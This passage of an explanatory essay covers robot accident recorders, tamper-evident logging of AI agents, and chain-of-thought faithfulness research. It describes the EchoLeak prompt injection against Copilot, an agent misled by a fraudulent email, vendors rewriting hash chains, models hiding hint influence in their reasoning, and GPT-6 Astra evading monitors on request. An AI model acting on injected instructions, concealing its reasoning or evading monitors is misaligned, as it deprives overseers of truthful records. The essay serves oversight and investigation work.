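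During the debriefing, someone suggested that the recorder also store a "heartbeat", a regular entry meaning that the robot is powered up and working. If the heartbeat continued while everything else read zero, investigators could rule out a power loss. If it stopped too, the laptop would also have to log the state of the Bluetooth link for them to tell whether the link had dropped or the exoskeleton had lost power.

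The investigators also found the data hard to interpret. Their team had no exoskeleton expert, and they asked for software that could plot values over time or play back the robot's movements. The 2020 chapter had proposed a team of at least five, including independent experts on human-robot interaction and on robot hardware and software, an engineer from the manufacturer, and a manager from the place where the accident happened. The engineer could explain the log, but both the engineer and the manager might have reasons to influence the findings. In Rose's case, for example, the complex's own cleaning rules had damaged the robot.

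Macrae and Hughes thought afterwards that they should have read the log before the interviews, so that they could ask more precise questions. They also saw a risk in this, because a log can be persuasive even when it covers only part of what happened. With two investigators, one could read the log while the other interviewed the witnesses without having seen it. They could then compare their conclusions before a second round of questions.

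### How much the trials prove

Winfield and colleagues conclude that the recorder played a "critical role" in supporting the investigation. That is plausible for the fall, but the trial could not establish it, because it staged only one event, the organisers had chosen the cause in advance, and a total loss of power is about the easiest fault to see in a log. A slightly inaccurate sensor, or a control system that misread signals from the wearer's muscles, would have been a harder test.

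No comparison group worked without the recorder. Paul testified that the exoskeleton had stopped responding, and the paramedic described the stiff arm, so a good investigator might have suspected a power failure anyway. In that case, the log would have raised their confidence without changing the answer. The team could have measured the log's contribution by giving the same witness statements to several pairs of investigators and the log to only half of them. The organisers know why the power failed, so they could score each pair's answer, a major advantage over real accidents, where the correct answer is often disputed. Scoring would work less well for the scuffle, because the published story leaves open whether Paul pushed Mike.

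The team accepts that its method lacks the strict repeatability expected of scientific experiments, but replies that the same is true of any experiment with real robots and real people. This is a fair point about the performance, since volunteers who improvise will never give the same one twice. But other researchers who work with people deal with this variation by testing many participants and using comparison groups. The team could film the interviews once and show them, with the saved log, to as many investigators as it could recruit, without repeating the accident.

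The same group designed the recorder, wrote the scenario and reported the result. A co-founder of Tribonix and the man who played the manufacturer's expert are among the paper's authors. Keeping the scenario from the investigators didn't make them independent of the project. Grieman, one of the pilot's two investigators, had written about two weeks earlier that "we are testing the ethical black box" (Grieman, 2022). Including Grieman departed from the original plan to keep project researchers off the team, though this matters less in a pilot than in a full trial.

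Macrae's position is more awkward. He co-wrote both the 2020 chapter and the plan for staging the accident. In *New paper*, Winfield (2024) says that Macrae led the investigation in all three trials. If that includes the care-robot trial of July 2022, he investigated an accident whose detailed solution he had already helped to write, unless the organisers had changed the cause.

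## Logs of AI agents as recorders, 2024–2026

The RoboTIPS researchers had to work out how to get the data out of each robot. AI agents are easier to record, because the harness already handles everything they read or do through their tools. The harder questions are how much to save, how long to keep it, and how someone outside the company that runs the agent can check that the log is complete and unaltered.

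### Research on agent visibility and incidents

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, were concerned with oversight in general rather than with accidents. They wanted regulators and others to be able to find out who uses agents, where, how and why, and they assessed three kinds of measure:

- agent identifiers, such as a label on a request to a bank that tells the bank an agent sent it, and possibly which one
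- real-time monitoring, in which software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can block them without storing anything
- activity logs, which keep some or all of the agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation

They left the contents of the log fairly open. It could cover tool use, reasoning, memory and running time, in detail ranging from a summary to every action of an agent in a high-risk setting. They also suggested combining the logs of several agents, since one agent can start others and a fault can spread between them. This works best when a company runs the agent as a service and therefore sees its inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer can choose not to keep a log.

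Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, asked a question closer to the NTSB's, namely what investigators need in order to explain an incident. Drawing on methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, they trace incidents to the system (its training, standing instructions and harness), to the context (the task, the tools and the information the agent came across), and to what they call cognitive errors, such as overlooking an input or misjudging what it means. They use the last term to describe an agent's behaviour and do not assume that it thinks like a person. To tell these causes apart, they want developers and the companies that run agents to keep three kinds of data:

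| Kind of data | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Activity logs | All inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the harness, including the chain of thought, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| System documentation | The exact version and settings, a list of changes to the training and the harness, and a secure way for investigators to run the same version |
| Tool information | What each tool can do, how the agent got access to it, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping basket |

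Much of this is too sensitive for a public report, so the company would publish a redacted version and keep the rest for investigators who ask.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for detailed records with EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers reported in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public accounts don't show whether Copilot failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or distinguished them and followed the attacker's anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the prompts the harness built from it, the chain of thought and the output. To judge whether the fix was adequate, they would also need the history of changes to Copilot's defences.

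*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that a report should describe an agent incident as a trajectory, the series of steps that led to the harm. It recommends including the full origin of any outside data the agent took in. The report should also record how much freedom the agent had at each point, because a user may let the agent take some actions alone and require approval for others.

### Following one payment through a trace

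Suppose the manager of a small theatre tells an agent to pay a lighting firm's March invoice. The theatre rents the agent from a software vendor, which runs the harness. Some time later the lighting firm complains that the money never arrived. A full trace would hold these steps:

| Step | What the trace holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | The manager's request, the agent's standing instructions (which require approval before it pays any new account), and the model's version and settings |
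| 2 | A search of the theatre's email, which returns the invoice for €480 and a later message giving a new account number |
| 3 | A question to the theatre's bookkeeping agent, and its answer that the invoice is genuine and unpaid |
| 4 | The model's request to pay €480 to the new account |
| 5 | The harness's check, which tests only whether the amount is below €500, and lets the payment through without asking the manager |
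| 6 | The bank's reply that it has accepted the payment |

The message with the new account number was fraudulent, and the logged search result shows that the agent took the number from it. A log of the payment alone would not show whether the agent had invented the number, copied it wrongly or taken it from somewhere.

They also need the model's full input at step 4, not just the original instructions, because harnesses often cut or summarise older text to make room. If the harness had dropped the rule about new accounts, the vendor has to fix the harness. If the rule was still in the input, the model failed to follow it, and the vendor should enforce the rule in software instead of relying on the model.

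The model's version and settings matter because investigators may want to rerun the model on the same input. One setting, the temperature, controls how random the choice of each token is. Vendors often replace their models, so a test a few months later may use a different model unless someone noted the version.

The trace should store both the action the model requested and the one the harness carried out, for the same reason that the ethical black box stores both the commanded and the actual position of a motor. With both recorded, step 5 shows that nobody asked the manager, and why. Step 3 leads to the bookkeeping agent, which has its own trace. Investigators need the matching entry in that trace to learn whether the agent ever received the new account number, and they can find it only if both traces carry a shared identifier.

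Saving the full input at every step looks wasteful because the harness normally resends the whole conversation to the model each time. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the inputs total about 5 million tokens, or 20 megabytes at four bytes per token. Saving only the changes takes 0.4 megabytes and loses no information, provided the log also records anything the harness removes.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a record with eight fields for each action:

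1. the action the model proposed
2. the automatic checks and their verdicts
3. any human approval, with the approver's identity and the text they saw
4. the command that actually ran
5. its effects
6. the sources the agent had consulted, and whether it was working on a test system or a live one
7. the versions of the agent's code and tools
8. the agent that delegated the task, if any, and how much authority it passed on

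This covers the theatre's payment well, including the missing approval. But the eight fields do not include the model's full input or its temperature, so investigators could not use them to rerun the model. The design leaves out the chain of thought because its form varies between suppliers, it can expose private or proprietary information, and some suppliers' contracts may forbid logging it. Ezell and colleagues want it kept because it may show how a hidden instruction diverted an agent. It seems worth keeping where the supplier allows it, even though a model's written reasoning does not always match the computation behind its answer.

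### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Different products log such data under different names, which makes it hard to combine traces or to write one tool that reads them all. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, is developing common names. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end, and linked spans make up a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent and for running one. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines another for each tool call. As of April 2026, the main fields for running an agent and its tools were these:

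| Requirement | Fields |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation; the model's supplier (on the agent's span) |
| Required if available or applicable | The agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; model requested; random seed; type of error |
| Recommended | Temperature; numbers of tokens read and written; the model that actually answered; the tool's name and the call's identifier |
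| Only if the user opts in | Standing instructions; messages to and from the model; list of available tools; what the agent passed to a tool and what came back |

With the default settings, the theatre's trace would therefore show that the agent ran a payment tool without an error, but not the amount, the account number or the fraudulent email. Neither the agent spans nor the tool span has a field for human approval.

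OpenTelemetry leaves the content out by default because it is often bulky and sensitive. Developers who want it can attach it to the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing. For live systems with a lot of data or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference in the span. The default is sensible for monitoring speed and cost, but a company that simply accepts it will have very little to give an investigator.

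Monitoring systems also often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. An airline that recorded one flight in ten would have no recording of most of its accidents. Under the conventions, software that uploads content to separate storage should do so whether or not the span is in the sample, which partly addresses this problem.

OpenTelemetry's AI conventions are still changing. Its *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for them. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports that the move took place in June and that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. Anyone who keeps traces for years should therefore record which version of the field names they used.

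### How a hash chain exposes an edit

OpenTelemetry's formats help a company find faults in its own system, but they don't stop the company from changing the log. The theatre's vendor might be tempted to do so, because its harness should have requested approval and a small edit could make it look as though the manager had approved.

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one letter gives a different one. In a hash chain, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before, and its own fingerprint covers that as well. Here are three entries from the theatre's log, with made-up fingerprints of four characters:

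| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads email with new account number | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent pays €480, no approval | 7c1e | b942 |
| 3 | Bank accepts payment | b942 | 2f08 |

If the vendor changes entry 2 to "manager approved", the entry's fingerprint changes too, for example to 51da. Entry 3 still contains the old fingerprint, b942, so anyone who recalculates the fingerprints will find the mismatch.

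Brian Kuan's halo-record, a free Python package, builds such chains for agents. Each tool call, model call, data access or approval becomes one line in a file, according to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. To calculate a record's fingerprint, according to the package's own page, *halo-record*, the software takes the record without its own fingerprint, includes the previous record's fingerprint, writes everything in a standard form so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and applies SHA-256, a common hash function. Real fingerprints have 64 characters, and the first record uses 64 zeros because it has no previous fingerprint to include. The calculation needs no secret key, so a customer can check the chain without the vendor's help.

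For the same reason, the vendor can rebuild the chain. After deleting entry 2, it can put 7c1e into entry 3 and calculate a new fingerprint for that entry, and the two remaining entries will fit together. *halo-record* warns that an operator can "delete the bad day and re-seal the chain". But the page also claims that a chain in the operator's own hands proves that nobody edited or reordered anything. Kuan, posting as brian_kuan, repeated the claim in *Show HN* on the forum Hacker News, and a reader asked why the operator couldn't also edit an entry and re-seal the chain. The reader was right, because the vendor can write "manager approved" in entry 2 and recalculate the fingerprints of entries 2 and 3, leaving no trace of the edit.

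Without outside help, a chain therefore exposes only disk faults and changes by someone who did not rebuild it, such as an intruder in a hurry. The checksum in the ethical black box draft has the same weakness. The chain's advantage is that a single fingerprint covers the whole history before it, so an outsider can detect later changes while storing very little.

### What a witness adds

A witness is someone outside the operator's control who regularly stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint, but never sees what the entries contain. In the example, the witness stores 3 and 2f08. If the vendor later deletes the payment and rebuilds the chain, only two entries remain. If it adds a harmless entry to restore the count, the third fingerprint is no longer 2f08. That fingerprint also changes if the vendor edits one of the three entries and rebuilds the chain. When the log has grown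 to 500 entries, the witness can still check that entry 3 has the fingerprint 2f08.

Log entries are protected only once the witness stores the numbers. If it does so once an hour, the vendor has up to an hour to rewrite recent entries. A witness also cannot detect an action that the recorder never logged. On Hacker News, brian_kuan replied to the critics that a vendor who delays will at least miss a scheduled checkpoint, and that the customer can see it was missed.

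Customers can act as witnesses themselves, and one commenter argued that a vendor who promptly sends them the log needs no third party. That would work for the theatre, but a regulator or insurer who arrived later would have to take the customer's word for which numbers it had stored, so an independent witness would help them. Kuan has a financial interest in the question because he plans to fund the project by selling a witness service. He told Help Net Security that most of the project's users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out, but that one AI standard now requires tamper-evident logs and insurers are starting to ask about them. *The Agent Record* (2026), a proposal with no official standing submitted to the internet's main standards body, also has witnesses countersign agents' logs.

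### Tests of tamper-evident recorders

Bindschaedler and colleagues add two layers to the hash chain. The recorder groups events into batches, usually of 100, and calculates one fingerprint for each batch. It then publishes the fingerprints on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain and no single company can rewrite.

They tested four kinds of tampering at ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000 events:

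| Tampering | Chain only | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and public ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second, consistent version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90 per cent figures understate the chain's performance because the researchers deliberately included the last event, which has no successor to expose a change. The chain would have exposed a single edit anywhere else in the log. The last row matters more because it represents a vendor rebuilding the chain, which only the public ledger exposed. These results follow from how the layers work, so the test mainly confirms that the code works as designed.

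Recording is fast enough to be practical. With all the layers, recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds, about 27 more than the 20.3 microseconds for ordinary logging. The paper describes the full 47.6 as the time the system adds. The slowest one per cent of events took roughly 30 milliseconds or more because the recorder was closing and signing a batch, which a live system could do in the background. Each event needed 512 bytes instead of 272. Most of the data was synthetic, but the researchers also replayed 38 events from five real runs of a coding agent, where the full system added about 14 microseconds.

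*AuditWeave* (2026), a similar recorder, was 93 times slower than the simplest alternative, adding an item to a list in memory, which takes almost no time. It still handled about 44,600 events a second on one processor core, or 22 microseconds each, while a step such as a model call typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

The cost of publishing the fingerprints depends on the ledger. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself, at the fees they assumed. At one event a second, an intruder could still rewrite up to 100 seconds of events before the batch's fingerprint is published. Batches of ten would cut that to ten seconds but cost ten times as much.

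They also planted failures in simulated logs and searched for them. When they looked for a particular safety check, a text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of which was right. A search of the structured fields returned only the right one. This supports recording checks and approvals in their own fields, but the researchers wrote both the failures and the searches, and they compared their system with plain text logs rather than a mature monitoring product. In these tests, no independent investigator used the recorder on a real incident.

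### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to open its own log file, whereas passengers cannot reach a flight recorder. The agent might delete the file by mistake while clearing disk space, or because it followed a hidden instruction in a web page. Halo-record runs inside the same program as the agent, which makes it easy to install but leaves its log exposed to deletion by the agent.

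The obvious remedy is to send each entry immediately to another machine, where the agent's account can add entries but not change or delete them. A stricter arrangement puts the recorder between the agent and the network, so that the agent can reach outside services only through it. However, as brian_kuan pointed out, such a gateway misses anything the agent does in its own code, which can include reading a database or writing a file. A company that wants a full trace needs to record in both places, and can then compare the two logs for gaps.

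None of this guarantees that the log is complete. The first limitation Bindschaedler and colleagues list is that the recorder misses any action that bypasses it, and that nobody can tell from the log alone whether single events are missing within a batch. They suggest that special hardware could prove to outsiders that an unmodified recorder was running and that tool calls had to go through it, but they have not built this. An intruder who controls the whole machine can also write false entries from then on, and a hash chain protects these just as it protects true ones.

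### Retention and zero-retention contracts

Companies delete agent logs mostly because of cost, privacy or contracts, rather than because the memory is full. Ezell and colleagues report that in August 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. They recommend that companies similarly keep agent logs for a standard period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. They also recommend a longer initial period for agents that can spend money or do serious harm.

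Thirty days is much longer than the 25 hours of a cockpit voice recorder, but an agent's mistake may take longer to notice than an air crash, which is obvious at once. If the lighting firm waits 45 days before asking for its money, the log will be gone. Chan and colleagues give the example of a recruiting agent whose bias might become visible only after years of hiring. For such uses, a company could keep the decisions and the stated reasons for them much longer than the full text of every step.

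Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the model's supplier stores nothing unless the law requires it, though Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that Google's no-logging option still kept logs for 72 hours. Customers can still keep their own trace in the harness, and probably should if they use agents for anything important. But if the supplier neither stores the chain of thought nor passes it on, no copy of it will exist. Ezell and colleagues accept that thorough investigation may then be impossible, and suggest that suppliers restrict who can have zero-retention contracts.

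### Redacting personal data

An agent with access to someone's email can log a great deal about that person and about everyone who writes to them. Chan and colleagues warn that logging a person's agents may amount to logging the person, and that governments or companies could abuse the logs for surveillance.

Halo-record stores a fingerprint and a summary of the data that an agent passes to a tool, but never the raw data. It first removes anything that matches common patterns for passwords and personal details. These patterns detect card numbers well but are poor at detecting private information in a sentence such as "the patient in bed four has leukaemia". The filter may well also delete details that investigators need, such as the account number, which is the decisive fact in the theatre's case. If the bank supplies the number, investigators can recalculate the fingerprint and check that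 it matches, but only if they can reproduce the rest of the data exactly. A fingerprint of something short, such as a phone number on its own, gives little privacy, because a computer can try every possible number until one matches.

Bindschaedler and colleagues store the full data in encrypted form, separate from the chain, with a different key for each event. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives only three keys. If a person has the right to have their data deleted, the company can destroy the keys and leave the chain of fingerprints intact as evidence against tampering. It must also destroy the key for the whole batch, because the software can recreate each event's key from it. A court that obtains the batch key could read every event in the batch. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, researchers have yet to examine in depth how to balance evidence and data protection.

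### Actions on other companies' systems

The theatre's vendor can log that its agent requested a payment and that the bank accepted. It cannot see who owns the receiving account or whether the bank's fraud checks raised an alarm. The bank knows both, but not why the agent chose that account. Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish the logs of the company that runs the agent, which help explain the agent's behaviour, from the tool provider's logs, which show its effects. Investigators need both sets of logs and a way to match them, such as an identifier that the agent sends with every request. Matching by time alone is risky because the companies' clocks may differ.

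Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that when one company's agent gives work to another's, the second agent's log should include the fingerprint of the request recorded in the first agent's log, along with a signed statement of what the second agent may do. If harm follows, the first company cannot easily deny having made the request, and the second cannot claim broader permission than it had.

They see disputes of this kind as the main reason to use a public ledger, because two companies that distrust each other may not have agreed on a witness beforehand. They say that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough within one company, and that companies with an agreed auditor may do better with a cheaper service. The ledger therefore has a fairly narrow use, since companies whose agents regularly work together can name a witness in their contract. It is more useful for agents that deal with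 strangers' websites.

A published fingerprint does not give anyone access to the log behind it. The bank could refuse to show its records to the theatre, and a company can lose its logs or, like Tesla, deny having them. Kuan told Help Net Security that after an autonomous agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

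## What can be kept of a neural network's reasons

If the theatre's vendor had kept a full trace, and a witness could confirm that nobody had edited it, investigators could establish that the rule about new accounts was in the model's input when it requested the payment. They would still not know why the model broke it. The draft standard for robots has a field for each decision and its reason, but a neural network computes nothing that could simply be entered there.

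### Why a network has no such field

A wheeled robot can log "obstacle detected" because a programmer wrote a rule about obstacles and had the program store a label whenever the rule applied. A language model contains no such rule about invoices. It converts its input into lists of numbers and passes them through layers, which multiply the numbers by weights and combine the results. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one token and repeats the process. The model uses the same weights to pay an invoice and to write a poem, and no single weight stands for "the bookkeeping agent confirmed it".

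Investigators mostly want to know which parts of the input affected what the model did. If the model would have paid without the bookkeeping agent's answer, that answer was not why it paid, even if the model wrote that it was. Investigators can look for such influences by reading the chain of thought, examining the numbers the network computed along the way, or running the model again.

### Planted hints

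The chain of thought looks most like a stated reason. Researchers test it by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the hint appears in the chain of thought.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biases to the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the biases shifted the models' answers to difficult reasoning problems without appearing in the written reasoning. Those models reasoned in writing only because the prompt told them to. Developers have since trained reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, and in 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them.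 When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than the others, so a long explanation is no sign of a complete one. (Another summary of the study, in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), gives the rate as less than 20 per cent.)

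Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. Five of the hints added text to the prompt, and these changed the answer to the hinted one in 10,276 runs. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

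| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Chain of thought acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag gives this as the correct answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

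The overall rate was 69.7 per cent, but rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Model size explained very little of the difference.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study and 39 per cent in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale words first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. It put the acknowledgement rate for the professor hint at 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9. A chain of thought can name the professor and then present the answer as the result of independent work, and the two methods would probably classify it differently.

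Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint, because a model's answer to a hard question can change from one run to the next. Young's sixth hint gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and models switched to that answer in 186 of 5,976 runs, about 3 per cent. If chance produced as many switches in the runs with the "earlier conversation" hint, that hint caused only about 464 of the 650, and the true rate of acknowledgement could be as high as 50 per cent.

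Even with a rate of 70 per cent, one of the better results, an investigator can't rule out that the fraudulent email was decisive just because the chain of thought doesn't mention it.

### Plausible reasons that mislead

Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) recounts that Arcuschin and colleagues found models that answered yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" At least one of the two chains of thought must have argued for a false conclusion.

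*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined what models wrote when their task was to stay faithful to a source that conflicted with what they would otherwise say. In 65.1 per cent of its chains of thought, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation, and its output then departed from the source. GPT-4o more often discussed the structure of the document and never mentioned the departure. These are older models, but the result matters for logging, because someone who read only Claude's reasoning would think it responsible, and would need the original instruction to see that the model had replaced the task with a different one.

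*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint tests are too strict, because a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems right for some purposes. The written steps of a calculation may have produced the result, even if something unmentioned led the model to choose that calculation. But an accident investigator is often looking for the influence that the text leaves out.

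### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why the text should sometimes be informative. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, numbers pass only forward, from the first layer to the last. A result computed in a late layer can reach the early layers only if the model writes it as a token and reads it again. The text therefore serves as working memory, and any long enough series of steps must pass through it. On easier tasks the model does not need the text, and may write its reasoning down only because training makes that likely.

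Later experiments broadly support this. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes research in which answers depended more on the written steps when the problem needed more computation and when developers had trained the model to reason. Large models without that training often didn't rely on the steps they wrote. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a finding that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A single chain of thought may therefore mix steps that produced the action with steps that had no effect on it.

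This is awkward for the theatre's investigators. Copying an account number from an email and requesting a payment takes little reasoning, so the model could do it without writing anything relevant. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that not every dangerous action requires reasoning.

They still think the text is worth keeping, because models that misbehave often write down what they are doing. One of their examples is "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", which would largely explain the theatre's loss. A flight recorder has no equivalent, since pilots do not normally say aloud why they are moving a control.

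Korbak and colleagues also warn that the chain of thought is a fragile source of evidence. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct results, and enough of this training could make the text drift away from readable English. If developers instead reward text that looks good, they may get reassuring text that no longer reflects the computation. New designs could also let models do more of their reasoning without text. Korbak and colleagues therefore ask developers to measure how much a monitor can learn from the chain of thought, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

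One difficulty is deciding what to measure. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Both are useful for a log, but a made-up argument could score well on both.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026 there was some evidence for the warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the reduced monitorability of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, among the most important facts about the launch. Monitorability here means how well a second model, the monitor, can work out what the first one did.

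OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. Astra performed a task, and the monitor then answered a question about it, such as whether a hint had influenced the answer or whether Astra had tried to cheat on a programming task. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. The score depends on two rates, the share of real cases the monitor caught and the share of innocent cases it cleared. Its name, g-mean², refers to the square of their geometric mean, which is the same as their product:

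g-mean² = (share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the real cases and clears 90 per cent of the innocent ones scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it clears none of the innocent cases.

The chain of thought alone generally gave the monitor less information about Astra than about its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length, but not everywhere. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent rationale.

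On the same health questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than its predecessor's did. In the open-weight models, by contrast, Young's word search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. An investigator cannot know in advance which text will show the influence, so a log should hold both the chain of thought and the final answer.

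OpenAI also found that, with its written reasoning switched off, Astra could complete far more tasks than earlier models. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can handle this way may have grown about tenfold. If so, the argument that models need to write out their reasoning applies to a shrinking share of what agents do. OpenAI does not plan to offer this mode to customers, but a model that can work without written reasoning may also write less of it in normal use.

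OpenAI found that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to, and that it has more control over its chain of thought than earlier models. The company reported no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning needed for a difficult task inside unrelated text. It also considers Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor. OpenAI was testing its own product, and it traced several of the differences between the models to mistakes by the monitor or the grader. But a company has little reason to exaggerate a result like this one.

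Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its numbers through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes a token. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. OpenAI said it was quite confident that architectural changes did not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought.

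### Who gets the raw text

Some suppliers withhold the raw chain of thought from customers, and sometimes from outside testers. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deceptive behaviour, could read Astra's chain of thought but not GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to use an older model for part of its comparison. A customer without access can log the final answer and the tool calls. In Young's tests, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B referred to the hint in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers, so a log without the raw text can omit nearly all of this evidence.

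Suppliers have at least one legitimate reason to withhold the text. Korbak and colleagues warn that if users could read every chain of thought, developers would be under pressure to train models to make it look safe, which could make it less informative. They make no recommendation either way. A supplier could keep the raw text for a fixed period and release it only to investigators, much as countries restrict access to cockpit voice recordings. This would reduce the pressure on developers while preserving the evidence, but the theatre would depend on the supplier to hand it over.

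### The size of stored activations

If the text is unreliable, the next possibility is to record the computation itself. Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. Take a model with 80 layers that produces 8,192 values per layer for each token and stores each value in 2 bytes:

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes ≈ 1.31 MB per token

A million tokens would take 1.31 TB, while the text itself takes about 4 MB. The earlier 100-step task, with 1,000 new tokens at each step, would need 131 GB. The true figure would be several times higher, because each layer also computes intermediate values that this calculation leaves out.

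Storing all of this is usually unnecessary, because anyone with the weights can recompute the activations. By a common rule of thumb, a transformer has about 12 × layers × width² weights. For this model that is roughly 64 billion weights, or 129 GB, about as much as the activations for 98,000 tokens. The supplier has to keep only one copy for all its customers. Investigators can feed the recorded text back into the model to recompute the activations, with only small rounding differences. The model does not have to generate the text again, so its output cannot diverge from the recording.

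With the weights and the text, investigators can choose after an accident which activations to examine, and can use methods that did not exist when it happened. The NTSB had no such option in the 737 cases, where nobody could go back and measure the rudder. Storing the activations makes sense mainly when nobody will preserve the weights.

### What researchers can read from activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a particular property in a network's activations. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought, and that probes applied afterwards did better. The activations can therefore contain evidence of an influence before the model writes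 anything.

But researchers normally train a probe on many examples in which they already know the answer, such as runs with and without a hint, so the theatre's investigators would have to suspect a particular cause before they could look for it. A probe also shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model used it. The network might represent the fact that the account is new without using it when requesting the payment.

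Other methods are meant to trace the model's computation. One is the attribution graph, a simplified map of which internal features contributed to an output. In a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found cases in which the model had been given an answer and made up a plausible line of reasoning to support it. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, the fabrication was visible in the attribution graph but not in the text. An investigator would want this kind of evidence, but a few cases in one model don't show that the method would work as a routine test.

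Results elsewhere are less encouraging. *Would this change your answer?* checks explanations of a model's behaviour against experiments that change the prompt. It found that the interpretability tools it tested gave no improvement, including on Qwen3-8B, a small model, with reasoning switched on. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that making interpretability reliable enough to oversee agents would take further breakthroughs. For now, investigators would do better to treat a pattern in the activations as a lead to test than as a finding.

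### Why the same input can give different outputs

Investigators can test such a lead by replay, running the same model again on the recorded input. At a temperature above zero, the software chooses tokens partly at random, so an exact replay also requires the random seed. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token, so the output should be the same every time, but in practice it often differs.

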